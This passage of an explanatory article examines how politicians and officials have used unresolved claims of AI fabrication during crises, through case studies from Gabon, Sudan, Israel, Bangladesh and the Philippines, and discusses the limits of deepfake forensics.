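# How political actors use unresolved claims of AI fabrication during crises

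## What a claim of AI fabrication is, and when it counts as unresolved

A fabrication claim is a public statement that someone used AI to make or alter a particular video, image or recording, whether or not the statement is true. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, made one on 2 September 2025, after President Donald Trump posted footage of a US strike on a speedboat and said the strike had killed 11 people. Ñáñez wrote that AI had very likely produced the video. NewsNation reported in *Venezuelan official questions validity of recent US strike, citing AI* that he posted an exchange with Google's chatbot Gemini in support.

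Officials, armed forces and campaigns have made claims of AI fabrication since 2017. Some were right, some were wrong, and others remained unresolved for as long as the answer mattered. A government that calls a video fake can avoid answering for what the video shows, and a faction that calls a leader's broadcast fake can then claim that the leader is dead.

### How people make synthetic media

The word "deepfake" began in 2017 as the screen name of a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in place of the performers' own, according to the Wordorigins.org entry *deepfake* (2026). The journalist Samantha Cole drew wider attention to him in a Vice article on 11 December of that year. Scholars have since used the word loosely. The definitions collected in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) range from any AI alteration that deceives to only those that impersonate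 a real person. "Synthetic media" is the broader term for any video, image or sound that AI generates or alters, and "deepfake" is most useful for the kind that imitates a real person or event.

Early face swaps took some work. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) describes a New York Times reporter who needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to put his own face on Pratt's body, and the result was only semi-realistic. Much of the early progress came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair two neural networks. The generator produces a sample that mimics a set of real examples, and the discriminator scores how well it did. The generator then adjusts and tries again.

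Newer systems mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. That change removed some of the flickers between frames that examiners had used as clues, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), and made it possible to animate a face from a single image. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes CausVid, a model that generates clips from a short text prompt or animates a still photograph.

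Artificial speech has changed in the same way. Engineers once made it by recording many sound fragments and rearranging them. Current models learn a person's voice, then use it to read typed text aloud (text-to-speech) or convert someone else's speech into that voice (speech-to-speech). The conversion now runs in real time on consumer hardware. Politicians are easy targets because so many recordings of them are public.

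Video can also mislead people without AI. In the week of the boat strike, two Venezuelan F-16s flew over a US Navy destroyer, and a clip of an F-16 went viral. Lead Stories' *Viral Video Of Venezuelan F-16 Was Published BEFORE U.S. Airstrike* (2025) traced the clip to a date before either event, so only the context was false. Mohamed (2026) reports in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* that false text and out-of-context material like this made up most of the disinformation in Sudan's civil war.

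Recycled and synthetic footage call for different tests. One earlier copy is enough to expose recycled footage, but searching for one cannot distinguish a synthetic clip from a genuine clip filmed this morning, because neither has an earlier copy. For such clips, examiners have to work from the file itself and its history. They may run a detector, which is software that estimates whether AI made an item. A false positive is an authentic item that a detector or a person judges to be fake. Examiners may also look for a watermark, a hidden mark that some AI generators put in their output so that others can recognise it later. Or they may have a signed recording, which carries a cryptographic record of the device or organisation that made it and of later edits. Most footage from a war zone has no such record. Dashti (2026) points out in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a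 legal study of the International Criminal Court (ICC), that even a careful chain of custody can prove that nobody changed a file after investigators collected it, but not that the file was authentic to begin with.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by calling real evidence fake, once people know that convincing fakes exist. The phrase comes from two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Chesney and Citron first posted their article in July 2018, and the California Law Review published it the following year. Most of their survey of harms concerns fakes that people believe. At the end they turn to a harm they call different in kind, because the lie in question is a denial. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

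1. Convincing fakes spread. The only scarce input is knowledge, and knowledge is hard to keep in a few hands.
2. The public learns about them, partly because well-meaning people issue warnings.
3. People who know that video can lie start to doubt video in general, and their doubt attaches to authentic recordings as easily as to altered ones.
4. Someone whom a genuine recording incriminates calls it a deepfake.
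5. Enough people believe the denial, or stop being sure, that the person escapes the consequences.

If Chesney and Citron are right, the liar's dividend grows in proportion to how well educators teach the public about deepfakes. They also considered a tactic in which the accused person forges a recording that contradicts the accusation. This is riskier than calling the original fake, because somebody may expose the forgery. They expected existing bias to help the accused, because people already look for reasons to reject what they would rather not believe, and "it's a deepfake" gives them one. In the long run, they argued, power would pass to whoever has the most prominent voice, which favours authoritarian leaders.

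In 2019 this was a forecast, which Chesney and Citron illustrated with an imagined accusation. Experimenters have since tested step 5, with mixed results. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, says people can now deny any reality by saying "It's a deepfake". He was quoted in the Associated Press story *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*, carried by the radio station AM 920 The Answer. The story contrasts this with 2016, when Trump offered an apology of sorts for his remarks on the "Access Hollywood" tape. The contrast is suggestive, but one apology is thin evidence of how politicians in general used to behave.

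Step 3 is also less automatic than it looks in the list. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked conversation between him and two other men. Most of the commenters on X whom Mohamed sampled did not believe him, most often because the recording had overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, which they thought no AI of the time could produce. Their knowledge of voice cloning's limits counted against his claim, so public knowledge of AI can reduce the dividend as well as increase it. This defence lasts only as long as those limits do, and a listener in 2026 has much less to rely on than those commenters had.

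### Four situations that look alike

On the day someone makes a claim, outsiders often cannot tell which of these they are looking at:

- A real item called fake. Trump told reporters in September 2025 that a video of someone throwing bags out of a White House window was "probably AI-generated", although, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune, his own staff had confirmed that it was real. Farid reviewed the clip too, and Newsday reported that he detected no digital watermark.
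- A fake item called fake. During India's 2024 election a phone call between the politician Swati Maliwal and a popular YouTuber spread online. Fact-checkers at Logically Facts called it a voice clone, and the detectors they and the nonprofit Witness used bore them out.
- An item whose status is unknown. In April 2023 a rival released a noisy 26-second recording in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse his own party of corruption. He called it "machine-generated". The news site Rest of World, in *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), arranged for three expert teams to test it, and they could not agree.
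- A general charge that names no item. At the same appearance where he dismissed the window video, Trump added: "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

Someone can gain a liar's dividend only by calling a real item fake. If the item is fake, they are telling the truth and deserve any benefit that follows. A general charge of fabrication that names no specific item cannot be refuted by testing. It may prepare listeners for a later denial, but strictly speaking it is not yet a fabrication claim.

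Items whose authenticity is unknown cause the most confusion. Thiagarajan may have falsely denied a genuine recording, or he may have been the victim of a forgery, and his denial would have read the same either way. Commentators who call every politically useful fabrication claim a liar's dividend are assuming that the disputed material is genuine. This matters more in a crisis, because an unresolved claim can push people to act whether or not it is true.

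A false claim of fabrication, meaning one about an authentic item, does not always benefit anyone. Ardol's seems to have gained him little among the people who replied to him. Sometimes the doubt comes from the audience and nobody is lying. In May 2023, amid rumours that the Sudanese paramilitary leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead, his account posted an audio message, and social media users wondered whether AI had made it. A forensic analysis that Witness arranged found it very likely authentic. Hemedti had nothing to gain from the doubt. Mohamed uses the term "perceived deepfake" to distinguish such cases from politicians' denials.

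### Who settles a claim

Examiners can settle a claim by testing the item, and an authority such as a court can settle it by ruling. The relevant audience can also settle it by making up its mind. Any of these can happen without the others.

Thiagarajan's case shows how much examiners' findings depend on the quality of the recording. On 25 April 2023 his rival released a second clip, 56 seconds long and much clearer, and the minister dismissed it much as he had the first. All three teams that examined the clips judged the second one authentic. A team at the University of Naples compared both with 50 minutes of clean audio from his speeches. The second clip matched throughout, while the first matched for a while and then drifted, which the team thought might be due to noise. Reality Defender, a company that makes detectors, called the first clip "very likely fake", and DeepMedia, another detector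 company, found it inconclusive.

A court decides whether an item is reliable enough to use for a given purpose, which is a narrower question than whether it is fake. Judges can admit a video while giving it little weight. Dashti argues that an ICC chamber should treat a detector's alert as a reason to look harder and never as proof in itself. Under his proposal, a party seeking extra scrutiny would have to point to something specific, such as a missing original or inconsistent metadata, rather than say only that videos can be deepfaked. The proposal is untried, since no ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind. Authorities outside the courtroom can also contradict themselves, as the White House did over its window.

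Audiences don't always judge a recording by the evidence of whether AI made it. In March 2024 somebody in Sudan used AI to make a recording of Hemedti apparently conspiring with civilian political leaders. Although its AI origin was public knowledge, people went on to share it as authentic, and national television broadcast it. In the same month the Israeli presenter Jonny Gould posted what he said was the voice of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, planning attacks on civilians. Investigators at the Sudanese outlet Beam Reports found that AI had generated it. Most commenters distrusted the post, but chiefly because they distrusted Gould, and few mentioned AI. They were right, but they would have rejected a genuine recording from him just as quickly. Mohamed warns that comments are an imperfect guide to what people believe, so this is a pattern to look for in other cases more than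 a measurement.

A fabrication claim counts as unresolved if the people whose decisions depended on the answer did not accept any finding about it, at least while the crisis lasted. A crisis here is a short period in which a coup, mass violence or war is a real possibility and decisions cannot wait for full information. A claim can therefore be unresolved even though a sound laboratory report exists, because the report came a week late or the officers making the decisions did not believe it. Delay is likely because checking a denial takes longer than making one. Dashti notes that authentication may require original files and devices, platform records and expert testimony, and that a claim can gain time for the person who makes it even if it persuades no one.

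Whose decisions matter will vary. Chesney and Citron thought capable intelligence services could weigh a suspect recording sensibly, but not every state has such a service, and even where one exists, an angry public can force a government to act. Unresolved claims can therefore affect crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis has a reason to strike first or escalate out of fear or error.

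### Four questions for every case

Cases are easier to compare if we ask who made the claim, what item it was about, what action it was meant to justify, and what test followed.

The claimant's position matters because a person in a recording usually knows whether he said the words, while a ministry looking at someone else's footage is often guessing. Naming the exact item also matters, because a label like "the Thiagarajan tapes" covers one clip that examiners agreed about and another that they disagreed about. The action can be a refusal to act, as when an official declines to investigate footage he calls fake, or it can be drastic. Officers who dismiss a proof-of-life video, a recording released to show that a leader is alive and able to govern, may be preparing to take his place.

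The weight of a test depends on who ran it, on which copy, and how soon. Some tests are inconclusive. When Trump released footage of another boat strike on 15 September 2025, Reuters ran it through its AI detection tool. According to the agency's note to editors, reproduced in Atlas News' *M007-EEUU TRUMP ATAQUE LANCHA DROGA*, a blurred area made it impossible to confirm whether anyone had manipulated the video.

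## Case reports: disputed videos of leaders said to be dead or unfit

When a leader drops out of sight, his staff can usually answer the rumours only by releasing a recording, but sceptics already distrust the staff. Since 2018, this has happened to Gabon's president Ali Bongo, the Sudanese paramilitary leader Hemedti and Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. All three were alive, and in each case someone claimed that the footage was AI-generated.

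### Gabon, 2018 to 2019

Bongo fell ill on 24 October 2018 in Riyadh, where he had gone for an economic forum. Four days later his spokesman attributed the illness to fatigue, Africanews reported in *Gabon govt warns against fake news, president still hospitalized* (2018). He had actually had a stroke. People in Gabon had reason to be wary of official statements about a president's health. When Bongo's father died in office in 2009, officials denied it for almost a day and shut down the internet for several hours, according to iNFOnews' *Gabon*.

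The government kept silent about Bongo's stroke for about six weeks. According to Africanews (2019), the Constitutional Court rewrote the constitution in mid-November so that the vice-president could chair the cabinet, and Bongo moved to Rabat, Morocco, at the end of that month. Early in December the public saw pictures of him with Morocco's king and a video of him receiving officials. The vice-president admitted the stroke only on 9 December. The government had a motive for hiding it. Julie Owono of the digital rights group Internet Without Borders explained in Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* that the constitution required an election within 60 days if Bongo proved unfit, and that the ruling family had no successor ready.

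On 31 December Gabonese television showed a New Year address that Bongo had recorded in Rabat. He looked stiff, and critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in the previous two elections, called the video a deepfake. He told Mother Jones that Bongo's face and eyes seemed "immobile" and that the eyes moved out of time with the jaw. The claim supported the argument that the presidency was vacant, and a vacancy would have meant an election that Moubamba could enter.

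Neither the forensics expert Hany Farid nor the detection company Deeptrace would give a definite verdict at the time. Farid thought something looked wrong with the video, while Deeptrace did not believe it was a deepfake. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who accused the government of hiding Bongo's condition, thought the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the changes.

Before dawn on 7 January 2019, a small group of soldiers took over the national radio station. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang of the Republican Guard, read a statement, which Financial Afrik's *Gabon coup d'Etat en cours minute après minute* (2019) reproduces in French. He began with the New Year address, saying Bongo had meant it to end the debate about his health but it had "reinforced doubts" about his ability to do the job (as translated in DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt*, 2019). He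 accused the men around the president of displaying a sick man who had lost several of his physical and mental faculties. He spoke of manipulation and theatre, and called the speech a disgrace before the world.

The soldiers' statement does not mention AI, a deepfake, a forgery or a double. Its central complaint, that a sick president was put on show, makes sense only if the video was real. Moubamba and the soldiers agreed that the government was hiding something, but Moubamba thought the video was false, while the soldiers thought it clearly showed how ill Bongo was.

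The rest of the statement is about other grievances. Ondo Obiang accused the generals of protecting the regime and blamed the country's rulers for the killing of young people after the disputed 2016 election. He told soldiers to seize armouries and airports. In the Egmont Institute's *Tensions running high in Gabon*, written that month, the analyst Eva Michaels attributed the coup attempt to the power vacuum and public anger since 2016, and did not mention deepfakes. The plotters were junior officers who had no support from the military hierarchy and did not control their own unit's weapons. Gendarmes retook the station within hours, killed two of the plotters, and later found Ondo Obiang hiding under a bed.

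The popular story that a supposed deepfake caused a coup seems to have become exaggerated as it was retold. In September 2019, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues wrote in *The State of Deepfakes*, a report for Deeptrace, that the soldiers had cited the video's odd appearance as proof that something was wrong with the president, which is close to what Ondo Obiang said. A month later, MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) said that the mere idea of deepfakes had been enough to speed up the country's unravelling. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) said that the military "believed the video was a fake", and the survey article *Face Deepfakes* (2025) said that the deepfake claim accompanied the coup itself.

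Talk of a deepfake may still have added to the suspicion that the officers hoped to exploit. According to Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*, the news site Gabon Review was asking in January 2019 whether the video was a deepfake. But Bongo's critics had doubted his health for two months before the video existed, and Mother Jones published Moubamba's argument two months after the coup had failed. The soldiers' stated reasons for acting included the video but not the claim that AI had made it, and nobody has shown that the claim influenced them.

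Later forensic work was consistent with Deeptrace's first impression. Ajder and colleagues reported that analysts had found no signs of manipulation. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to some mix of makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. These findings don't prove that the video is authentic, and they came far too late to affect the events of 7 January, but nobody has produced positive evidence that it was faked.

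The doubts about Bongo changed as he returned home in stages. On 15 January, in Libreville, he attended the swearing-in of a new government, which was closed to the press and public. An official video showed him in a wheelchair with his eyes fixed, and he left again within a day. By March, people were saying that a clone or lookalike had replaced him. His spokesman replied that people in the city had seen him in person and that some had been able to approach him, according to Africanews's *Gabon dismisses rumors president is 'cloned'* (2019). In July a trade union coalition announced, without evidence, that he was dead, and police arrested four of its officials.

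On 16 August 2019 Bongo appeared before international press cameras for the first time in ten months, laying a wreath and walking with difficulty on a cane. The next day crowds came to see him at the Independence Day parade. Africanews' *Gabonese judge sitting on Bongo's medical eligibility case suspended* (2019) quotes a spectator who said people had called him sick "but he was able to greet us". These appearances showed that he was alive, but the soldiers had questioned whether he could govern, and the authorities kept outsiders from testing that. A Libreville court had already refused to order a medical examination. After the parade, officials withdrew the accreditation of Radio France Internationale's correspondent, who had reported on the president's physical condition there.

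Bongo stayed in office until other officers removed him in August 2023. Two years later, their government granted amnesty to participants in the 2019 coup attempt and to its own members for the 2023 coup (International IDEA, *Government grants general amnesty to participants in 2019 and 2023 coups*, 2025).

### Sudan, from April 2023

War broke out in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that Hemedti leads. Within weeks, army supporters were saying that he was dead and that all evidence to the contrary was AI-generated. Mohamed reports that notable politicians endorsed these claims. She could not trace the claim that his footage was fake to its first post, so it is unclear whether someone in the army's command started it or whether it began among civilians who wanted it to be true.

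Moubamba had objected to one video and given reasons that an examiner could check, whereas Hemedti's opponents objected to every recording, including those his side had not yet released. No single test could refute them, because proving one clip authentic would not prove that the others were. People who thought AI was an unlikely explanation could instead claim that the man shown was a twin, a stand-in or a humanoid robot.

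The purpose of the claim is harder to establish. It suited the army, since the RSF would look closer to defeat without its commander, and it appealed to a public that had suffered at the RSF's hands. Mohamed thinks some people saw Hemedti's death as a deserved punishment, while others hoped it would end the war. The claim looks more like wartime propaganda than a justification for any particular decision. When the politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for his own leaked conversation in July 2023, he added that it was now easy to imitate anybody's voice, "even those who are deceased". Readers in Sudan would have recognised the reference to Hemedti, which Ardol was using to make his own false denial more plausible.

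Examiners did not support the claim. Witness's analysts had judged the audio message of May 2023 very likely authentic, and Mohamed reports that deepfake detection contradicted the AI explanation for the footage more generally. Around the turn of 2024, Hemedti toured several African capitals and met presidents in person. Yet in a survey by Beam Reports, nearly half of those who had seen a video of him after the death rumour still distrusted it or were unsure. Because the question was about video, the result does not show whether the tour changed minds.

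### Israel, March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Over the next two weeks Netanyahu visited bombed towns, a hospital and military bases, but journalists had little or no access to him and his office distributed the footage, according to the Reuters report *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026). i24NEWS reported in *Is Benjamin Netanyahu Dead?* that rumours of his death come up in every round of Israeli fighting. This time, because of the war, schools were closed, public gatherings were banned and most Israelis were staying near shelters, so few people could have run into him.

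Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traced the rumour for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On 9 March, posts claimed that missiles had hit the Netanyahu family's homes, and on 11 March Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting. On 12 March he gave his first press conference of the war, by video link. Viewers shared a screenshot in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers, a well-known flaw of older image generators, and concluded that he was dead and the video was AI-generated. He had five fingers on each hand throughout the broadcast, but poor copies had distorted the light on his hand.

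Fakes also circulated. One video, probably AI-generated, showed a man who looked like Netanyahu lying on rubble while two rescue workers merged into each other. Somebody also forged a post from his office saying that officials were trying to contact him.

Unlike the Sudanese rumour, this one had the backing of an official outlet, Tasnim, a news agency that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) runs. Tasnim had already called an earlier video "likely made using artificial intelligence", according to Mediaweek's *Why Netanyahu released a proof of life video*, and for several hours Iranian state media reported that Netanyahu was dead or badly wounded. On 15 March a state agency carried an IRGC vow to kill him if he was still alive.

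Netanyahu replied that day with a video from a café in the hills outside Jerusalem. He joked that he was dying for coffee and held up his hands for viewers to count his fingers. Reuters matched the interior to older pictures of the café and confirmed the date from photos and clips of the visit that the café had posted. The next day Tasnim published an article headed "New Video of Netanyahu Proves Fake". Its evidence included a screenshot of a detector result posted on X, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews report, *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (2026). Grok, X's built-in chatbot, gave users contradictory answers, sometimes calling the clip a deepfake.

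Better-qualified examiners mostly disagreed with Tasnim. GetReal Security, the detection company Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound. Two computer scientists at Northwestern University got mixed results from the videos they analysed, but confirmed that a screen in the café showed a date in 2026, which sceptics had read as 2024, again from a low-quality copy. Others argued that the guards' face masks dated the clip to the COVID-19 pandemic, but Israeli bodyguards also wear masks to hide their identities. The café's own pictures are stronger evidence than any detector result, because a forger would have needed the café staff's help.

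On 16 March Netanyahu posted a clip of himself chatting with people outdoors, and viewers said that his ring vanished partway through. On 17 March he appeared with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said that President Trump had asked him to make sure the prime minister was all right. A video from the military command centre in Tel Aviv followed on 18 March, and sceptics found fault with its lighting and reflections, according to The Tribune's *Israel tries and fails to put Netanyahu death rumours to rest*. On 19 March he met foreign reporters in person in Jerusalem and told them, "I am alive — and you are all witnesses," according to The Forward's *‘I’m alive!’: Netanyahu speaks in-person amid ongoing online rumors claiming he’s dead*. The rumour of his death persisted after the briefing, according to the next day's headline of Deccan Herald's *'First of all, I just want to say I’m alive'*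 (2026).

Whether the claim counts as unresolved depends on the audience. Israeli ministers and generals, and the US government, could deal with Netanyahu directly, so they did not need forensic analysis to make decisions. At least some of the wider public remained unsure. Iran's commanders were the most important audience for the course of the war, and what they believed is unknown. An agency that answers to them called the café video fake, but propagandists often publish claims their superiors know are false.

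### Why proof of life is hard to give

A proof-of-life video has to be authentic and recent, and it has to show that the leader can still do the job. A detector addresses only whether the video was forged. An authentic recording may be months old, which is why the date on a café screen became a point of dispute. Even a recent one may show a man who cannot do his job, as the soldiers in Libreville said Bongo's video did.

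In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering. Boháček and Farid then trained a model on more than eight hours of genuine footage of him (*Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, 2022). The model learned his habitual expressions and gestures so that it could flag an impostor who lacked them. The method suits a healthy leader who is often on camera. It would probably have raised a false alarm for Bongo, because a stroke can change the mannerisms that such a model learns.

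The same difficulty arises when an enemy releases the picture. In January 2026 Trump posted a photograph of Venezuela's captured president, Nicolás Maduro, in handcuffs. Journalists hesitated to accept it, partly because earlier posts had contained AI-altered images, and The New York Times found detection tools of little help, according to Poynter (2026). Deepfakes of Maduro were spreading at the same time. Netanyahu has since made his own social media account a less credible source. In July 2026 he posted an AI-made campaign video mocking his rival Gadi Eisenkot (Fox, 2026, *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot's fallen son*), which anyone who doubts his next proof of life can cite.

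In all three cases, people had little independent information before anyone mentioned AI. Bongo had been out of public view for more than two months, Sudanese audiences had few news outlets they trusted, and Israel's wartime rules kept reporters away from Netanyahu. This order suggests that a lack of information contributes to doubt. But these cases became famous because doubt took hold, so they would not include a leader who disappeared for a month without causing rumours.

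More footage from the same source did little to settle doubts, because each new clip gave sceptics fresh details to examine and they could repeat the objection they had made to the last one. The most helpful evidence came from people the leader did not control, namely the crowd in Libreville, the café's staff and the foreign press. Even this evidence has a limit. The reporters in the room on 19 March could see Netanyahu for themselves, but almost everyone else saw both him and the reporters on video.

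## Case reports: leaked recordings and confessions that politicians called fake

Netanyahu's office wanted people to believe its videos, but when an opponent or a foreign government leaks a recording, the person on it has good reason to want people to disbelieve it.

Politicians, officers or their lawyers called leaked recordings or confessions fake in Sudan and India in 2023, the Philippines in 2024 and Bangladesh in 2025. Several laboratories and a court examined the Bangladeshi recording, but no examiner seems to have published a finding on the Philippine one.

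### Sudan, 2023

A leaked conversation between Mubarak Ardol, Nour Al-Daem Taha and Abdelwahab Jameel included damaging remarks about Sudan's 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. On 16 July, three months into Sudan's war, Ardol posted a "Joint Public Statement" in his own name and Taha's. He argued that samples of their voices were easy to find, that AI had advanced, and that their political rivals had used both to produce the recording.

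His argument showed that a forgery was possible but gave no evidence that one had occurred. Mohamed concludes from Suliman (2024) and public investigations that the recording was authentic. At one point she dates the leak to June, and if that is right, the two men waited at least two weeks before calling it a fake. The claim justified only their refusal to answer for the remarks, and no court or ministry had to rule on it.

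### Why a copy of a recording is hard to judge

An examiner has to ask separately whether the voice belongs to the named person, whether somebody cut or rearranged the speech, and whether software produced it. A good clone will pass a voice comparison, because the software is designed to imitate the voice. A recording spliced together from a person's genuine sentences can pass both the voice comparison and a test for synthetic speech.

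Short clips make voice comparison harder. The first recording of the Tamil Nadu minister Palanivel Thiagarajan lasted 26 seconds, enough for perhaps 60 or 70 words, so many of a speaker's habits would occur once or not at all. Phone calls make it harder still, since an ordinary line carries only the middle range of the voice. Sharing apps may also compress the clip, which discards faint sounds such as breaths, room echo and background hiss that examiners rely on to find joins and traces of synthesis. A copy also has its own creation date and contains no reliable information about the device that made the original.

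This damage can make a genuine recording seem fake or a fake one seem genuine. It can make a real voice seem to drift, which may be why the teams disagreed about Thiagarajan's first clip. Noise can also hide the joins in a forged recording, and a forger can add noise for that purpose. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, note that experts have often failed to reach a firm conclusion about disputed material, and give faked audio as their example.

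An examiner who has the original file avoids much of this trouble, and a witness can testify about who stored the file and where. The Bangladeshi prosecutors had evidence close to this.

### Bangladesh, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Bangladeshi students protested against a quota that reserved civil service jobs for relatives of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. Security forces shot protesters, the protests grew into an uprising, and on 5 August the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. UN investigators estimated that up to 1,400 people died.

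The most damaging evidence against Hasina was a phone call on the night of 18 July. In it she says that she has authorised her forces to use lethal weapons and that "wherever they find [them], they will shoot". Police later identified the other speaker as Sheikh Fazle Noor Taposh, then mayor of Dhaka South. The recording came from her own government's National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre, which had recorded many of her calls, according to BBC's *Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests* (2025). Somebody leaked the recording in early March 2025.

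Prosecutors already had the Taposh call by then. Their investigator, Tanvir Hasan Zoha, testified that on 23 December 2024 he seized 69 clips of Hasina's calls and the call records of three mobile numbers, supervised by an engineer from the monitoring centre. Digibanglatech's *Audio Allegations* (2025) reports that he found the Taposh call among the clips and sent it to the forensic branch of the police's Criminal Investigation Department (CID). On 13 January 2025 the International Crimes Tribunal, the domestic court that later tried Hasina, ordered the CID and the telecom regulator to verify the recordings, according to The Daily Observer's *ICT orders verification of Hasina's voice recordings* (2025).

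The CID's examiner, Inspector Rukunuzzaman, matched the voices to Hasina and Taposh. The police answered to the government that had replaced Hasina, so a sceptic could fairly want independent confirmation. The BBC gave the leaked copy to Earshot, a group of audio forensics experts. They heard telephone frequencies and background sounds, and inferred that somebody had probably played the call through a speaker and recorded it in the room. They also found the faint hum of mains electricity throughout, which counts against editing because a cut would normally interrupt it. But if the hum came from the room where the call was played, it shows only that nobody cut the second recording. Earshot therefore also studied the rhythm, intonation and breathing of Hasina's speech and the level of background noise. It found no sign of editing and thought it highly unlikely that software had generated the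 voice.

Phone records provided another check, independent of the sound. The Daily Star's *July uprising* reports that the nonprofit Tech Global Institute analysed the recording for the newspaper and judged it authentic. The newspaper then looked into the phone numbers. Documents showed that Taposh's number had called a number that night that was registered with the Prime Minister's Office and that Hasina had used since at least 2019. A forger would have had to fit the conversation to a real call in the records, which somebody inside the state could have done but few others could.

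Hasina's side gave differing replies. A spokesperson for her party, the Awami League, told the BBC that the party could not confirm whether the tape was authentic, and the party also said the tape showed no unlawful intention. According to Zoha's interview in Digibanglatech's *How Digital Evidence Proved the July Uprising War-Crimes Case*, her son, Sajeeb Wazed Joy, wrote on Facebook that the voice dated from the 2016 attack on the Holey Artisan café in Dhaka, then deleted the post. Zoha takes the deletion as an admission, but it is weak evidence of one. If he describes the post correctly, though, Joy had accepted that the voice was his mother's, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI made it.

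Md Amir Hossain, the lawyer the tribunal appointed to defend Hasina, made the AI claim in court. She gave him no instructions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2025), so he could not ask her about the conversation he was denying. In Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina trial*, the journalist David Bergman criticised Hossain for calling the phone conversations AI creations without organising any independent tests. The Daily Observer's *Hasina's lawyer claims Abu Sayeed killing video was AI-generated* (2025) reports that Hossain also suggested to a witness that AI had produced the footage of the protester Abu Sayeed's killing, but the witness denied this. Hossain made a better argument when he said, according to Voice7 News, that a court should not rely on one government agency's report and that independent laboratories should cross-check it. Earshot and Tech Global Institute had by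 then done so for journalists.

On 17 November 2025 the tribunal convicted Hasina in her absence and sentenced her to death. Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina ordered use of drones, helicopter, lethal weapons to kill* reports that the judges cited the CID laboratory's finding that the calls were genuine and not AI-generated, and added that they had listened to the recordings in court and thought them authentic. Their listening is weak evidence, because cloned voices are made to sound authentic. The former police chief, Chowdhury Abdullah Al-Mamun, gave stronger evidence when he confirmed that Hasina had ordered the use of lethal weapons. He was a defendant who had turned state's witness and received only five years, so he had something to gain. But if the recordings were forged, his testimony, the phone records and two outside examinations would all have to be misleading in the same way.

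The tribunal's failings don't count against the 18 July recording, because people outside the tribunal tested it. Human Rights Watch objected that Hasina had no lawyer of her own choosing at her trial and that her appointed lawyer called no witnesses. Opinio Juris' *Accountability as Instrument* (2026) adds that the judges barred cross-examination on evidence they described as contradictory. In January 2026 the same tribunal refused to let foreign experts compare the voices in a different call, between a former law minister and a former adviser to Hasina. The judges said there was no scope for such testing at that stage, according to The Business Standard's *ICT rejects Anisul-Salman's plea to test call recordings by foreign experts*. In another of the tribunal's cases, Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2026) found one passage repeated almost word for word in fourteen witness statements.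 Because of these failings, the tribunal's acceptance of a recording is weak evidence when nobody else has examined it.

The meaning of a recording can still be disputed after it is authenticated. On 14 July 2024 Hasina spoke by phone to the vice-chancellor of Dhaka University about the protesters. The CID found the recording of this call authentic too, and the tribunal held that in it she disclosed an order to kill students. In Prothom Alo's *Full ICT Tribunal judgment raises more questions about Hasina-Maksud conversation*, Bergman objects that the crucial Bangla phrase can mean "I have told them" as easily as "I have already ordered". The judgment uses "I have told you" in the transcript and "ordered" in the findings. Bergman accepts that Hasina gave the order of 18 July but disputes the first charge, which covers the days before it. For that charge, the 14 July call is the only direct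 evidence of an instruction to kill.

Hasina received life imprisonment on that charge, and prosecutors have appealed for a death sentence. The news agency bdnews24.com reported in *Appeal unheard, extradition stuck a year after Sheikh Hasina’s death sentence* (2026) that the appeal still had no hearing date, although the law allows 60 days to settle an appeal. Hasina missed the deadline for her own appeal and remains in India.

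### The Philippines, 2024

The Philippines has kept troops on Second Thomas Shoal, an atoll in the South China Sea, since it deliberately grounded an old warship there in 1999. China claims the shoal too, and by early 2024 its coast guard was firing water cannon at the boats that supplied the troops. On 6 May 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries had agreed early that year on a "new model" for these supply runs. He said the Philippine chain of command had approved it and that Manila had abandoned it after one run on 2 February.

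The Chinese embassy in Manila gave selected news outlets a recording and transcript of a 3 January phone call, according to The Diplomat's *Philippines to Probe Recording of Alleged South China Sea Agreement* (2024). The supposed speakers were a Chinese official and Vice Admiral Alberto Carlos, head of the military's Western Command, which was responsible for the area. In Rappler's summary of the transcript, Carlos agrees to limit each supply run to one coast guard ship and one civilian vessel and to give China two days' notice. He also says that the defence secretary, the armed forces chief and the national security adviser have approved. If the transcript was accurate, China could describe every larger supply run as a broken promise.

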